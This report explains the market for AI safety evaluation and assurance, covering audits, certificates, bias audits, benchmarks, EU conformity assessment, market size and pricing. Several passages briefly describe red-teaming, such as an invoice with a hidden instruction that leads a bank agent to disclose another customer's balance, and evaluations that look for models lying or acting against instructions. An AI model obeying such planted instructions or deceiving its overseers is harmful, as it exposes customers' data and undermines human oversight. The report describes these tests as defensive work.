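# The market for AI safety evaluation and assurance

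## What are AI assurance and safety evaluation, and who needs them?

AI assurance is the work of measuring an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and telling other people how far they can trust it. Companies that build AI do some of this work themselves, and companies that use AI buy it from outside firms as audits, certificates and security tests. Separately, researchers, many of them in non-profits, government institutes and AI laboratories, test whether the most capable models could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone attack a power grid or by acting against instructions during long unsupervised tasks. The two kinds of work share a vocabulary and some methods, but they differ in who pays for them and who is harmed when they go wrong.

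A developer is a company that trains a model, and a deployer is a company that uses someone else's model in its own product or work. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests.

### Evaluation, red-teaming, audit and certification

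Evaluation is the broadest of these terms. Brundage and colleagues apply it to any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Usually researchers give the system questions or scenarios and study its responses. Some evaluations test what a system can do, such as hacking, and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Still others examine a company's safety procedures. Developers often summarise the results in a document called a system card, published with a new model. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from such results about untested settings.

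Red-teaming is evaluation in which the tester acts as an attacker and tries to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. A red-teamer testing a bank's chatbot might upload an invoice containing a hidden instruction to reveal another customer's balance.

An audit checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, using evidence the public cannot see, such as internal records and staff interviews. If an evaluator finds that a model helps with a certain share of dangerous requests, an auditor would ask whether the company had promised to block those requests and whether it kept that promise. Part of an audit is verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as the amount of computing power the company says it used for training.

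Certification is a formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets a published standard. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses certificates for individual assurance professionals and for the methods that assurance firms use, such as a test for bias. In accreditation, a national body (UKAS in Britain) examines the organisations that test and certify, to confirm that they are competent and impartial. Certificates and audit reports can become outdated because developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

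Most definitions of assurance cover all of this. The British government breaks it into three steps, which the trade association techUK (2024) summarises as gathering data on how a system functions, assessing its risks against benchmarks and standards, and communicating the findings in a report, dashboard or certificate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) also counts audits, red-teaming, conformity assessments and impact assessments as assurance. But usage is not settled. Kim and Lai (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish assurance from audit and take the template for their assurance report from business accounting. A company offered "AI assurance" therefore has to ask which activities the price includes.

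### Who does the checking

Developers can test their own models, which they know best and can look inside, but they also want to sell them. Martin Cooper, writing for BCS, the British professional body for IT, reports that 35 members of the public in government focus groups distrusted checks done only by profit-seeking developers, and cared as much about who did the checking as about what the checks involved.

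The developer can instead hire a contractor, such as a security firm. The contractor brings skills and a fresh perspective, but the developer chooses the questions and pays for the work. An independent third party does not take instructions from the developer or depend on it for income. It may be a university group, a government institute or a single researcher who finds a flaw in a public product and has no arrangement with anyone. Such researchers often struggle even to report the flaws they find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many did not know about existing reporting channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers.

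In everyday use, "third-party evaluator" means any organisation outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims. The term covers both hired contractors and universities, so it is a poor guide to independence. Some evaluators fall between these two. NPR reports that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, takes no payment from AI companies. But METR depends on them for access to unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing power, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

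An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator who works inside a developer with some of the access an employee has. Anthropic announced the first such partnership in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving embedded evaluators access comparable to that of the developer's senior staff who do similar work.

### One model, from its developer to a bank

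Banks already use frontier models to serve their customers. Anthropic says the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use its Claude models, and Barclays uses Claude to process 120,000 client emails a day, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026). Starling, a British app-based bank, offers an assistant that answers customers' questions, draws up budgets and sets up savings plans on request, as its deputy chief information officer explained in TechRadar's *We've removed the biggest barrier to customer AI adoption*.

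Suppose another bank wants a similar customer-service agent, one that can act on an account as well as talk about it. The agent will run on a frontier model trained by a developer. Before release, the developer's staff test how reliable the model is, whether it refuses dangerous requests and what a criminal could do with it. The developer pays for these tests and may invite or hire outsiders to do more. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test some models at public expense. The managers who decide on the release can read the full results, while the bank gets the system card. If the testers overrate the model's reliability, customers of every deployer may get wrong answers. If they miss its ability to help someone break into a hospital's network, the victims are people who never bought anything from the developer or the bank.

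A software vendor may then build the agent by writing instructions for the model and connecting it to the bank's systems. The vendor pays for an audit or a certificate to show customers, and whoever approves purchases at the bank reads it. A faulty check, or a sound check of an older version, can leave the bank with a faulty product. Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at the firm Polsinelli, points out in PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* that a vendor can switch the underlying model, or introduce agents, under a contract written before those features existed.

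At the bank, the questions become specific to the agent's job. Boyd recommends that a bank write down what the agent may do alone, which customer data it can reach, which decisions need a person's approval and who can shut it down. Security staff or a hired firm then try to manipulate the agent. The bank pays for these tests, and its risk officers read the results. If the tests miss something, the agent may send a customer false information or make a payment she never authorised. The customer is harmed first, but the bank that paid for the tests will probably have to put the matter right, and may also face a complaint or scrutiny from its supervisor.

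Bank supervisors read some of this work as well. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised its guidance on statistical and financial models in April 2026 with two other agencies. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the agencies left out generative AI and AI agents because they are too new and fast-changing. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for those technologies, which has assurance as one of its six headings and creates no new requirements for banks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) cites the framework's example that a simple rule-following program with authority to start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

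*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to private bodies that a government would license to check AI systems. One model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside check. The paper proposes tying each finding to a particular version, purpose and group of users, and not letting anyone apply it to another setting.

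### Commercial assurance and long-range safety evaluation

The vendor's certificate and the bank's security test are commercial assurance, which is sold to a customer and usually covers one product, one use or one company's procedures. The bank wants to know whether this agent will do this job without losing money or breaking rules. It has little reason to ask what the same model could help other people do elsewhere.

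Long-range safety evaluation tests whether a frontier model could cause severe harm through long autonomous work, or harm that appears late or falls on outsiders. It covers the model whoever is using it, including the developer, since a model can do damage inside the laboratory before it reaches any customer. Evaluations of frontier models and audits of deployers can't replace each other. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a deployer would be fully credible only if the underlying frontier model had also been audited, and that high-risk uses still need their own checks.

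People call these risks "long-horizon" in two senses. The first refers to the length of the task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model works. As the horizon grows, a model can carry out longer chains of action without supervision, and a mistaken or malicious chain can go further before anyone notices.

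The other meaning concerns when the harm occurs. Brundage and colleagues include emotional dependence on AI systems and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks that auditors should examine. Such dependence can build up over months of conversations that each look harmless. A bank's agent could similarly harm customers' finances by nudging thousands of them towards slightly worse savings habits.

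The length of an AI system's tasks doesn't determine how long its harm takes to appear. An agent might spend an afternoon on hacking that would take a skilled person weeks and do its damage the same day, while a chatbot that never attempts a task longer than a minute might do harm that takes years to show. Both cases matter to the market for testing, because a short check of single conversations before a product launch would catch neither kind of harm.

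Commercial assurance and long-range evaluation overlap most clearly in cybersecurity. The bank's red-teamers try to take control of its agent, while evaluators of frontier models test whether a model can break into other people's systems, and both jobs require people who know how to attack computers. Their findings can also apply beyond the system tested, since some flaws affect many general-purpose systems at once, as Longpre and colleagues note. A trick that works on one bank's agent may work on many products.

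Banks are also targets for attackers who use AI. According to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), some regulators fear that AI-enabled attacks or rogue agents could undermine global financial stability, and European supervisors are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that someone in China had probably used two AI tools, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, in a hack on South Korean banks. Banks therefore have a commercial reason to care what attackers can do with frontier models, even if their own customer-service agents work perfectly.

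### Four ideas from economics

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. A neighbour who hires a band for a garden party pays the musicians, but not the people next door who lose a night's sleep. The hospital in the bank example is in the same position as the people next door, because it took no part in the sale of the model that helped its attackers. The bank's customer is a less clear case. She is outside the contract between bank and vendor, but she can complain to the bank, which can write the vendor's liability for such errors into the contract.

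A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who don't pay. Street lighting is an example, because one person's use leaves no less light for others, and nobody can switch off the lamps for a single household that didn't contribute. A published evaluation of a frontier model is also a public good, because every bank, insurer and government can read it, whoever paid for it. A confidential test of one bank's agent is not, because the bank can withhold the report from others.

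An audit is a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. A driver whose garage has replaced a part may never learn whether the old one was worn out. Similarly, a clean audit report looks much the same whether the auditor searched hard or barely looked. In 2025, the UK government found that the quality of goods and services in the country's AI assurance market was unclear, and that even the certificates meant to demonstrate an assurer's competence were hard to judge.

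In an issuer-pays arrangement, the party being evaluated pays the evaluator. The name comes from the bond market, where the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it. A house sale works this way when the seller commissions the survey that the buyer will rely on, and the surveyor hopes for more work from sellers. The arrangement is the same when AI developers commission their own outside evaluators, or when a vendor buys a certificate to show to banks. It is different when a bank hires a firm to test the bank's own agent for internal use, because the bank will read the report itself and wants to hear about the faults. If the bank then gives the same report to its supervisor as proof of good conduct, the arrangement becomes issuer-pays.

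## What do commercial AI assurance products check?

Commercial assurance products include certificates that may cover how a whole company manages its AI, audits that may cover a single hiring tool, and benchmarks that compare models on a fixed set of tasks. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by Britain's technology department (DSIT), found that suppliers mostly sell two kinds of product: technical tools that assess AI systems directly, and advice, training and procedures that help companies organise their own checks. At the time, Britain had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance.

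Buyers are most familiar with methods that resemble checks they already carry out. Among the British businesses DSIT surveyed, 98 per cent were familiar with risk assessments and 94 per cent with compliance audits, but only 62 per cent with bias audits and 35 per cent with red-teaming.

### Certificates for management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to meet its objectives for AI. ISO intends it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products. A company following the standard must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibility for the systems, monitor them in use and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from, and the company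 must justify any it omits. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or a test that a model must pass.

UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) show how one certifier applies the standard. UL asks for governance policies, risk assessments, and records of how the client developed and validated its models and where its data came from. Its staff may also inspect the client's premises, sometimes unannounced. If the evidence satisfies UL, it issues a certificate that typically lasts three years, provided the client passes a further check at least once a year.

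Under UL's terms, the client must report any change that could affect its conformity, such as a change to models, data, uses or outside suppliers. It must report material changes before they go live. If the client fails to report a change, the certificate becomes invalid. A vendor whose agent runs on another company's model may therefore need a new assessment when it switches models, though UL decides this case by case.

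The client may advertise that its AI management system conforms to the standard, but it may not suggest that UL endorses or guarantees any AI system. UL's terms also rule out certification of a separate product or of its safety, and they cap UL's liability at what the client paid for the service. The certificate is evidence about a product only so far as good procedures lead to good products. Kim and Lai treat that link as widely accepted, but note that proving it would take long studies across several fields.

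A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 to supplement its general rules for bodies that certify management systems. The final draft, from earlier that year, bars certifiers from advising their clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also bars them from carrying out a client's internal audits, even if the audits are called something else. The audit team needs to know the client's type of AI and line of business, and the draft notes that one person may not have all the necessary skills.

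ISO's published edition also has a mandatory annex on how long an audit should take. The draft bases audit time on the number of people who work on the client's AI systems, with adjustments for other factors. Such a rule should make it harder for certifiers to win clients by offering shorter audits.

### Accountants' attestation reports

Companies that handle other firms' data often show their customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls. The company's managers describe their system and state that its controls meet the criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which governs these reports. The accountant then tests that statement. Every report covers security, and the company can add any of availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy.

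A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. The accountant might take a sample of former employees and check when each lost access to the system. The report has no expiry date, but it describes a period that has ended, so customers usually ask for a new one every year.

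Afterwards the company may say that an accountant has examined its controls. It shares the full report, including any failed controls, with customers and others who know enough to interpret it. The criteria apply to data services of every kind, so a vendor could have a security report with no failed controls while its agent misstates a bank's overdraft fees.

An accountant can also attest to a claim about AI itself, for example that a company reviews every model before release. The value of the result depends on the level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion that the claim is fair. Limited assurance takes less work, and the accountant reports only that they found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong.

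### A bias audit in numbers

New York City requires employers that rely on certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have had each tool independently audited for bias within the past year. The auditor needs the tool's past decisions and the candidates' sex and race or ethnicity. If the tool has made too few decisions, the auditor may use test data.

The main calculation has two steps. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects, and then divides it by the selection rate of the most successful group. The result is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants and sends 268 of them on to an interview:

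| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 180 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 88 | 22% | 0.73 |

The impact ratio for women is 22 divided by 30, or about 0.73. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. New York's law has no such threshold. The employer must publish a summary of the audit with the ratios, but the law does not require it to stop using a tool because of a low ratio. The employer may say that an independent auditor has examined the tool, which is a much weaker claim than saying the tool is fair.

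The ratio doesn't show where a gap comes from. The 1,000 people might have applied for two different jobs, with the tool selecting the same share of men and women for each: 40 per cent of applicants for the sales job and 10 per cent for the management job. If 400 of the men and 160 of the women applied for the sales job, the totals would match the table, yet the impact ratio within each job would be 1. Opposite biases in two jobs can also cancel out and leave a total that looks fair.

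Small samples make the ratio unstable. If a tool selects 18 of 60 men and 8 of 40 women, the women's ratio is 0.67. If it had selected two more women, the ratio would have been 0.83 and passed the four-fifths rule. A fair tool could easily produce a ratio of 0.67 by chance in this sample of 100, but in the sample of 1,000 it would produce a gap as wide as the one in the table less than 1% of the time.

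The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks good candidates, since a tool that chose at random would usually score close to 1 with enough applicants. New York's audit leaves out age and disability, so a tool could reject nearly everyone over 50 and still have perfect ratios for sex and race.

### Red-teaming and benchmarks

Red-teamers who test a deployed application attack the whole product, including its instructions, the tools it can use and the data it can reach. They record their prompts and the system's responses so that the client can reproduce each fault. Their report usually ranks the faults by severity, and they may repeat the successful attacks after the client fixes them. The findings apply to the version they attacked and have no standard period of validity. Clients tend to keep the report confidential and tell customers only when the test took place and what it covered.

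Red-teaming that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If red-teamers make 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within roughly 230 attempts, which software can make cheaply. This estimate also assumes that real attackers use the same methods as the red team, and an attacker who invents a new one may succeed much more often.

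A benchmark gives many models the same tasks so that their scores can be compared. The company Vals AI publishes such comparisons for work in fields including law, finance and tax. One of its benchmarks contains tasks for an entry-level financial analyst, such as finding figures in company filings. Vals AI grades the models' answers against criteria set in advance. It keeps many of its questions private, because a developer could otherwise train a model on them and raise its score without making it better at the job.

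A benchmark score doesn't expire, but it applies only to the model version and technical set-up that were tested. A vendor may quote the score of the model it uses, although that score may not hold for the vendor's product, where the model has different instructions and tools. Benchmarks also usually have no pass mark that separates an acceptable model from a dangerous one.

### AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents

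AIUC-1 combines a review of procedures with tests of the product. The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also connects certification with insurance. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a service that supports companies seeking the certificate, lists 51 requirements for AIUC-1, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. The requirements fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

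Vendors have considerable freedom to decide what to submit for assessment, because the standard does not define "AI agent". According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, such as those that act with the most autonomy or handle the most sensitive data. AIUC's staff then look for gaps in the company's policies, safeguards and testing, and help to close them. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks.

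Audits cover the agent itself as well as written policies. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation to audit against the standard, says the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements for outside testers to check at least every three months whether the agent produces harmful outputs, including deception, bias, risky advice and angry responses, and whether it strays outside its job.

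Auditors repeat the review of controls every year. AIUC also updates the standard each quarter, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents. Frequent testing makes a certificate less likely to describe an outdated agent, but a vendor could still change the model or its instructions the day after a quarterly test. A vendor that passes may claim certification for the agents it submitted, which is more relevant to a buyer than a claim about the vendor's management.

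AIUC writes the standard for its own scheme, accredits the auditors, carries out technical tests and helps applicants fix their shortcomings. Other firms do some of the work. For example, BSI, the British standards body, audits applicants' policies and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Still, ISO's draft rules for certifiers would bar a body from giving specific advice on a client's AI management system and then certifying it.

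### Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and judging whether a person is creditworthy. The assessment covers risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

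For most uses on the Act's list, including hiring and credit, providers assess their own systems. They examine their own quality management and technical documentation, then sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. An outside organisation, called a notified body, helps assess some biometric systems. Outside bodies also assess AI in certain products, such as many medical devices, that already need independent approval under other EU laws.

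A notified body's certificate lasts for up to four years for the listed uses, and up to five for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. A provider's own assessment has no fixed term, but a substantial modification to the system requires a new one. After a successful assessment, the provider may attach the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that their goods meet EU rules. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears beside the mark; if there is no number, the mark is based on the provider's own assessment.

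The Act wouldn't treat a bank's customer-service agent as high-risk merely because it answers questions about accounts. If the bank also let it assess whether customers qualify for a loan, the agent would probably need a conformity assessment for that use.

### One customer-service agent, several kinds of evidence

If the vendor of the bank's customer-service agent has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the bank learns that somebody at the vendor is responsible for AI risks, that the vendor has a procedure for reporting and correcting faults, and that an outside auditor has seen evidence of both. The bank doesn't learn how often the agent pays the wrong person. It also needs to check the certificate's scope, which may cover only one department or group of products.

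An AIUC-1 certificate would also show that testers had recently attacked this specific agent. To judge how far those tests apply, the bank would have to compare the tested version with the one it plans to buy. For example, an agent that could only read account balances during the tests poses different risks once the bank lets it move money.

A red-team report gives the bank the most specific information. It might show that an instruction hidden in an uploaded invoice made the agent disclose another customer's balance in 3 of 200 attempts. The bank could then restrict the agent's access to customer records, ask for a retest, or keep the invoice feature switched off. But a red team looks for ways to make the agent fail, so its report may contain little about how well the agent handles ordinary customer questions.

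The bank would find a benchmark more useful when choosing between models. If one model completes 95 per cent of a set of banking tasks and another 85 per cent, the bank has a reason to prefer the first. But a 5 per cent failure rate would mean 500 failures in every 10,000 requests, and the bank can't tell from the average whether those failures would involve branch opening hours or payments. The benchmark's tasks may also not resemble what this bank's customers ask for, so the bank would still need to test the agent on its own products, rules and customer requests before the launch.

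### Evidence on the quality of the checks

Few of these methods come with evidence that they work. Kim and Lai cite an earlier review in which about two-thirds of responsible AI tools lacked even suggestive evidence that people could use them effectively. Buyers will therefore often be unable to look up how well a particular kind of audit has performed elsewhere.

Some tools use questionable measures. Kaye and Dixon reviewed 18 AI governance tools, ranging from questionnaires to software, for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. In *Risky Analysis* (2023), they reported that 38 per cent of the tools mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three problematic methods. Two of the methods, SHAP and LIME, are meant to explain why a model reached a particular result. SHAP estimates how much each input, such as a borrower's income or age, contributed to a prediction.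 LIME builds a simple model that approximates the complex model's results for cases similar to the one being explained. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, told Kaye and Dixon that LIME was unstable and that SHAP-based methods also had limited effectiveness.

The third method is the four-fifths rule. Kaye and Dixon object to its use outside US employment law, where it originated. Only one of the 18 tools appeared to name the rule, but others referred to software packages that draw on its 80 per cent threshold, such as Aequitas and IBM's AI Fairness 360. An auditor in another country could therefore apply an American hiring guideline to loans or housing without realising it.

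The 38 per cent is 7 of 18 tools, all of them from governments and international organisations, so it is weak evidence of how often commercial auditors use poor methods. It also counts passing mentions the same as built-in calculations. A US government framework counted because it cited AI Fairness 360 as an example of available guidance. A tool from Singapore's central bank counted too, although the bank warned in one document that techniques such as SHAP and LIME could themselves introduce bias. Still, the study shows that official endorsement doesn't guarantee a sound measure, which matters because commercial auditors and their clients may borrow methods from official guidance.

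In January 2026, Kim and Lai released a prototype of a full assurance process to try to supply better evidence. The assessor first identifies the people connected with a system, from the managers who commissioned it to members of the public affected by it. The assessor then interviews them about each stage of the system's life, starting with the decision to use AI at all, and collects data, code and documents. Finally, the assessor rates both how the team worked and the results it achieved on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

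The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means that the assessor did not get enough access to perform the evaluation. This is useful because a company can't get a favourable report by refusing to share evidence.

Two members of the research team tried the process on a private company's tool for tagging business documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. At the company, managers had pushed for the project to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. A designer described the outcome as "building something that no one was asking for", and the tool was never used. At the housing agency, a staff member who used the system wanted to know how it affected people later on, but had no way to find out.

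An ordinary test of the tagging model could have missed the company's main mistake, which was building the tool at all. The pilots are weaker evidence about the method's accuracy. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the assessment of results. They were also testing their own method on only two projects, one of which had already ended. A university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC provided part of the funding. Kim and Lai themselves describe the work as exploratory and call for studies that follow systems over time and compare teams that use the process with teams that don't.

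Six outside experts also commented on the process. Most found it sound and thought trained assessors could use it, although some worried that different assessors would reach inconsistent judgements. One expert, a lawyer at a large car manufacturer, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams knew the business and the system better.

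### What the products leave out

The sellers state many of the limits themselves. UL's terms leave the client solely responsible for testing and monitoring its AI systems and for all their output. A SOC 2 report covers the controls that managers chose to include. A New York bias audit compares groups of candidates but does not assess whether the employer hired the right people or treated them well afterwards.

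Most of these products also cover only one company or one use. A conformity assessment under the AI Act concerns a system's intended purpose, and the Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. AIUC-1 includes harm to society among its six headings, so it covers more than the customer's own losses. But its certificate applies to the agents that a vendor submits and doesn't establish what the underlying model could do for another user with different tools and no safeguards. One expert whom Kim and Lai interviewed also found their process less suitable for general-purpose AI.

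Harm that builds up slowly, such as an agent's effect on customers' savings, is hard to find with any of these methods. A quarterly test for offensive, deceptive or dangerous outputs might find nothing wrong. To detect it, someone would have to follow the customers' finances for months or years and compare them with those of similar people who had not used the agent. None of the standard products described here includes such a study.

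## How large is the commercial market, and what do buyers pay?

The best official estimate of the market for these products is British. DSIT reported in November 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing about 12,572 people and producing £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA). GVA is roughly a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for goods and services, so total sales were higher than £1.01 billion.

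The consultancy Frontier Economics produced the estimate for the government. Contracts Finder (2023), the official register of public contracts, lists a £159,725 award to Frontier for AI assurance research between November 2023 and March 2024, apparently for this study. If so, the figures for 2024 mostly describe the market in 2023 or very early 2024.

### Which firms the British estimate includes

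Frontier counted four kinds of firm:

| Kind of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms | 182 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

Only the 84 specialised companies sell assurance as part of their core business. They account for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion total, or about £4.3 million each. The other 440 firms contribute £0.65 billion, or about £1.5 million each. To include a developer, Frontier had to separate its assurance work from the rest of its business, which is difficult because the engineers who build a model often test it as they go. Nearly two-thirds of the total therefore depends on a judgement about what counts as assurance rather than development, and DSIT's main report doesn't give the share of these firms' business that was counted.

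Large general firms employ few of the people who do this work. Specialised companies and AI developers employ 96 per cent of the workforce. The remaining 500 or so people are spread over 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters, an average of fewer than three each.

The estimate overstates what companies spend on independent checks. Developers are the largest group of suppliers and also major users of assurance, and in-house adopters are companies that check AI for themselves. The UK government acknowledged in its 2025 roadmap that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The estimate also understates the total amount of assurance work, because Frontier left out universities, research institutes and other non-profits, which don't sell commercial services.

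DSIT also reported rapid growth. A 2023 government study had found only 17 specialised assurance companies, so the number had apparently risen fivefold in about two years. Some of that rise may come from a more thorough search or a broader definition. The roadmap also gives a figure of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", without explaining how it relates to the 524. The difference may be foreign companies that operate in Britain.

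According to DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, the British AI sector had 5,862 firms and a GVA of £11.8 billion. Assurance would equal about a twelfth of that GVA, although the two estimates overlap because many of the firms counted in assurance are themselves AI developers.

### From £1 billion to £18.8 billion

In *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, Frontier Economics projected that the market could grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the same rate as in the previous five years. That is about 18 per cent a year. Frontier describes this as possible even if many of the current barriers to growth remain.

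DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), published ten months after the department's 2024 report, gives a much larger figure of over £18.8 billion by 2035, if Britain addresses "barriers to widespread AI adoption". The market would have to grow by an average of about 30 per cent a year for 11 years to reach that size. Ministers told Parliament the same day that the market could be worth "as much as" £18.8 billion, so the figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. Neither Frontier's summary nor DSIT's 2024 report mentions it, and the roadmap does not show how it was calculated.

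The £18.8 billion figure depends on how much AI is used in general. DSIT calls assurance a derivative product, meaning that demand for it rises as companies use more AI. This is plausible, but sales of assurance need not keep pace with the use of AI. A company that runs ten agents instead of one may test them itself, or buy software that tests all ten for little more than the price of testing one. An assurance market of £18.8 billion would be about 60 per cent larger than the entire British AI sector was in 2024.

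One of the forecasts behind DSIT's optimism is hard to believe. DSIT cites a prediction that the British AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035, but it also cites an estimate that the global AI industry was worth $184 billion in 2024. The British market alone would have to grow to more than five times that size in 11 years.

Frontier also estimated unmet demand, the gap between what suppliers were selling and what customers might be willing to spend, at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. The range is wide, and the evidence comes partly from interviews with people in the market, who may be too hopeful about what customers will buy.

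Investors and campaigners have published far higher numbers. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024), a think-tank paper calling for government support for the industry, put the global market at $276 billion by 2030. Juniper Ventures, which invests in AI assurance start-ups, published the same figure that year. Juniper's forecast started from about $1.6 billion worldwide in 2023 and assumed that the market would more than double every year. Frontier's estimate for Britain alone is not far below that starting point, so the two estimates clearly cover different things. Juniper benefits if other investors believe in the market, and its forecast is weak evidence of the market's future size.

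### What certificates, audits and tests cost

Most prices are private. Certifiers and auditors usually give a quote after the client has described its staff, systems and sites, and neither side has much reason to publish the price. There is no reliable public average for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate or a New York bias audit. Online guides give price ranges, but many come from companies that sell help with certification.

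In its 2021 impact assessment for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the provider of a high-risk AI system costing about €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the Act's requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verifying that the system met them. Together, that is between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's cost.

The largest expense may be the quality management system a company needs before any assessment. In a study that supported the impact assessment, the research institute CEPS and two consultancies estimated that a company without such a system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A large manufacturer probably has one already and could extend it to AI. A start-up with one product would have to pay for the system out of that product's sales.

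These forecasts predate the law, and nobody has yet checked them against real invoices because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. They also predate AI agents that run on another company's frontier model, which are harder to document than the systems the Commission had in mind. Since most providers will assess their own systems, much of the cost will be staff time, which never appears as a price.

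Private companies rarely disclose what they pay for red-teaming an AI agent. The work resembles an ordinary penetration test, in which security specialists try to break into a computer system, and sellers can price it in the same way. Companies that sell penetration tests to the British public sector through the government's G-Cloud scheme have to publish their rates, which are often around £1,000 a day per tester. At that rate, two testers working for two weeks would cost about £20,000. A red-teamer who understands both hacking and language models may charge more.

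### What sets the price

An assurance firm mainly sells its staff's time, so it bases its price on the number of days an audit takes. If a small vendor needed ten days of auditing for its first certificate and three days in each of the next two years, at £1,200 a day, the certificate would cost £19,200 over its three-year life. If the vendor's AI team then tripled in size, ISO's draft rules would require a longer audit, which would cost more even if the product stayed the same.

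The hours also depend on the scope of the work. Testing whether an agent reveals account balances takes less time than testing everything it can do with twelve connected tools. Buyers can lower the price by narrowing the scope, for example by submitting only one of six agents for certification. Two certificates with the same name may therefore represent very different amounts of work.

A well-known auditor can charge more for the same hours because buyers can't easily judge the quality of an audit and rely on the auditor's reputation instead. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups similarly relied on familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks, and did not always want to know how the checking worked. A new firm with better tests may have to charge less than a famous firm until it builds its own reputation.

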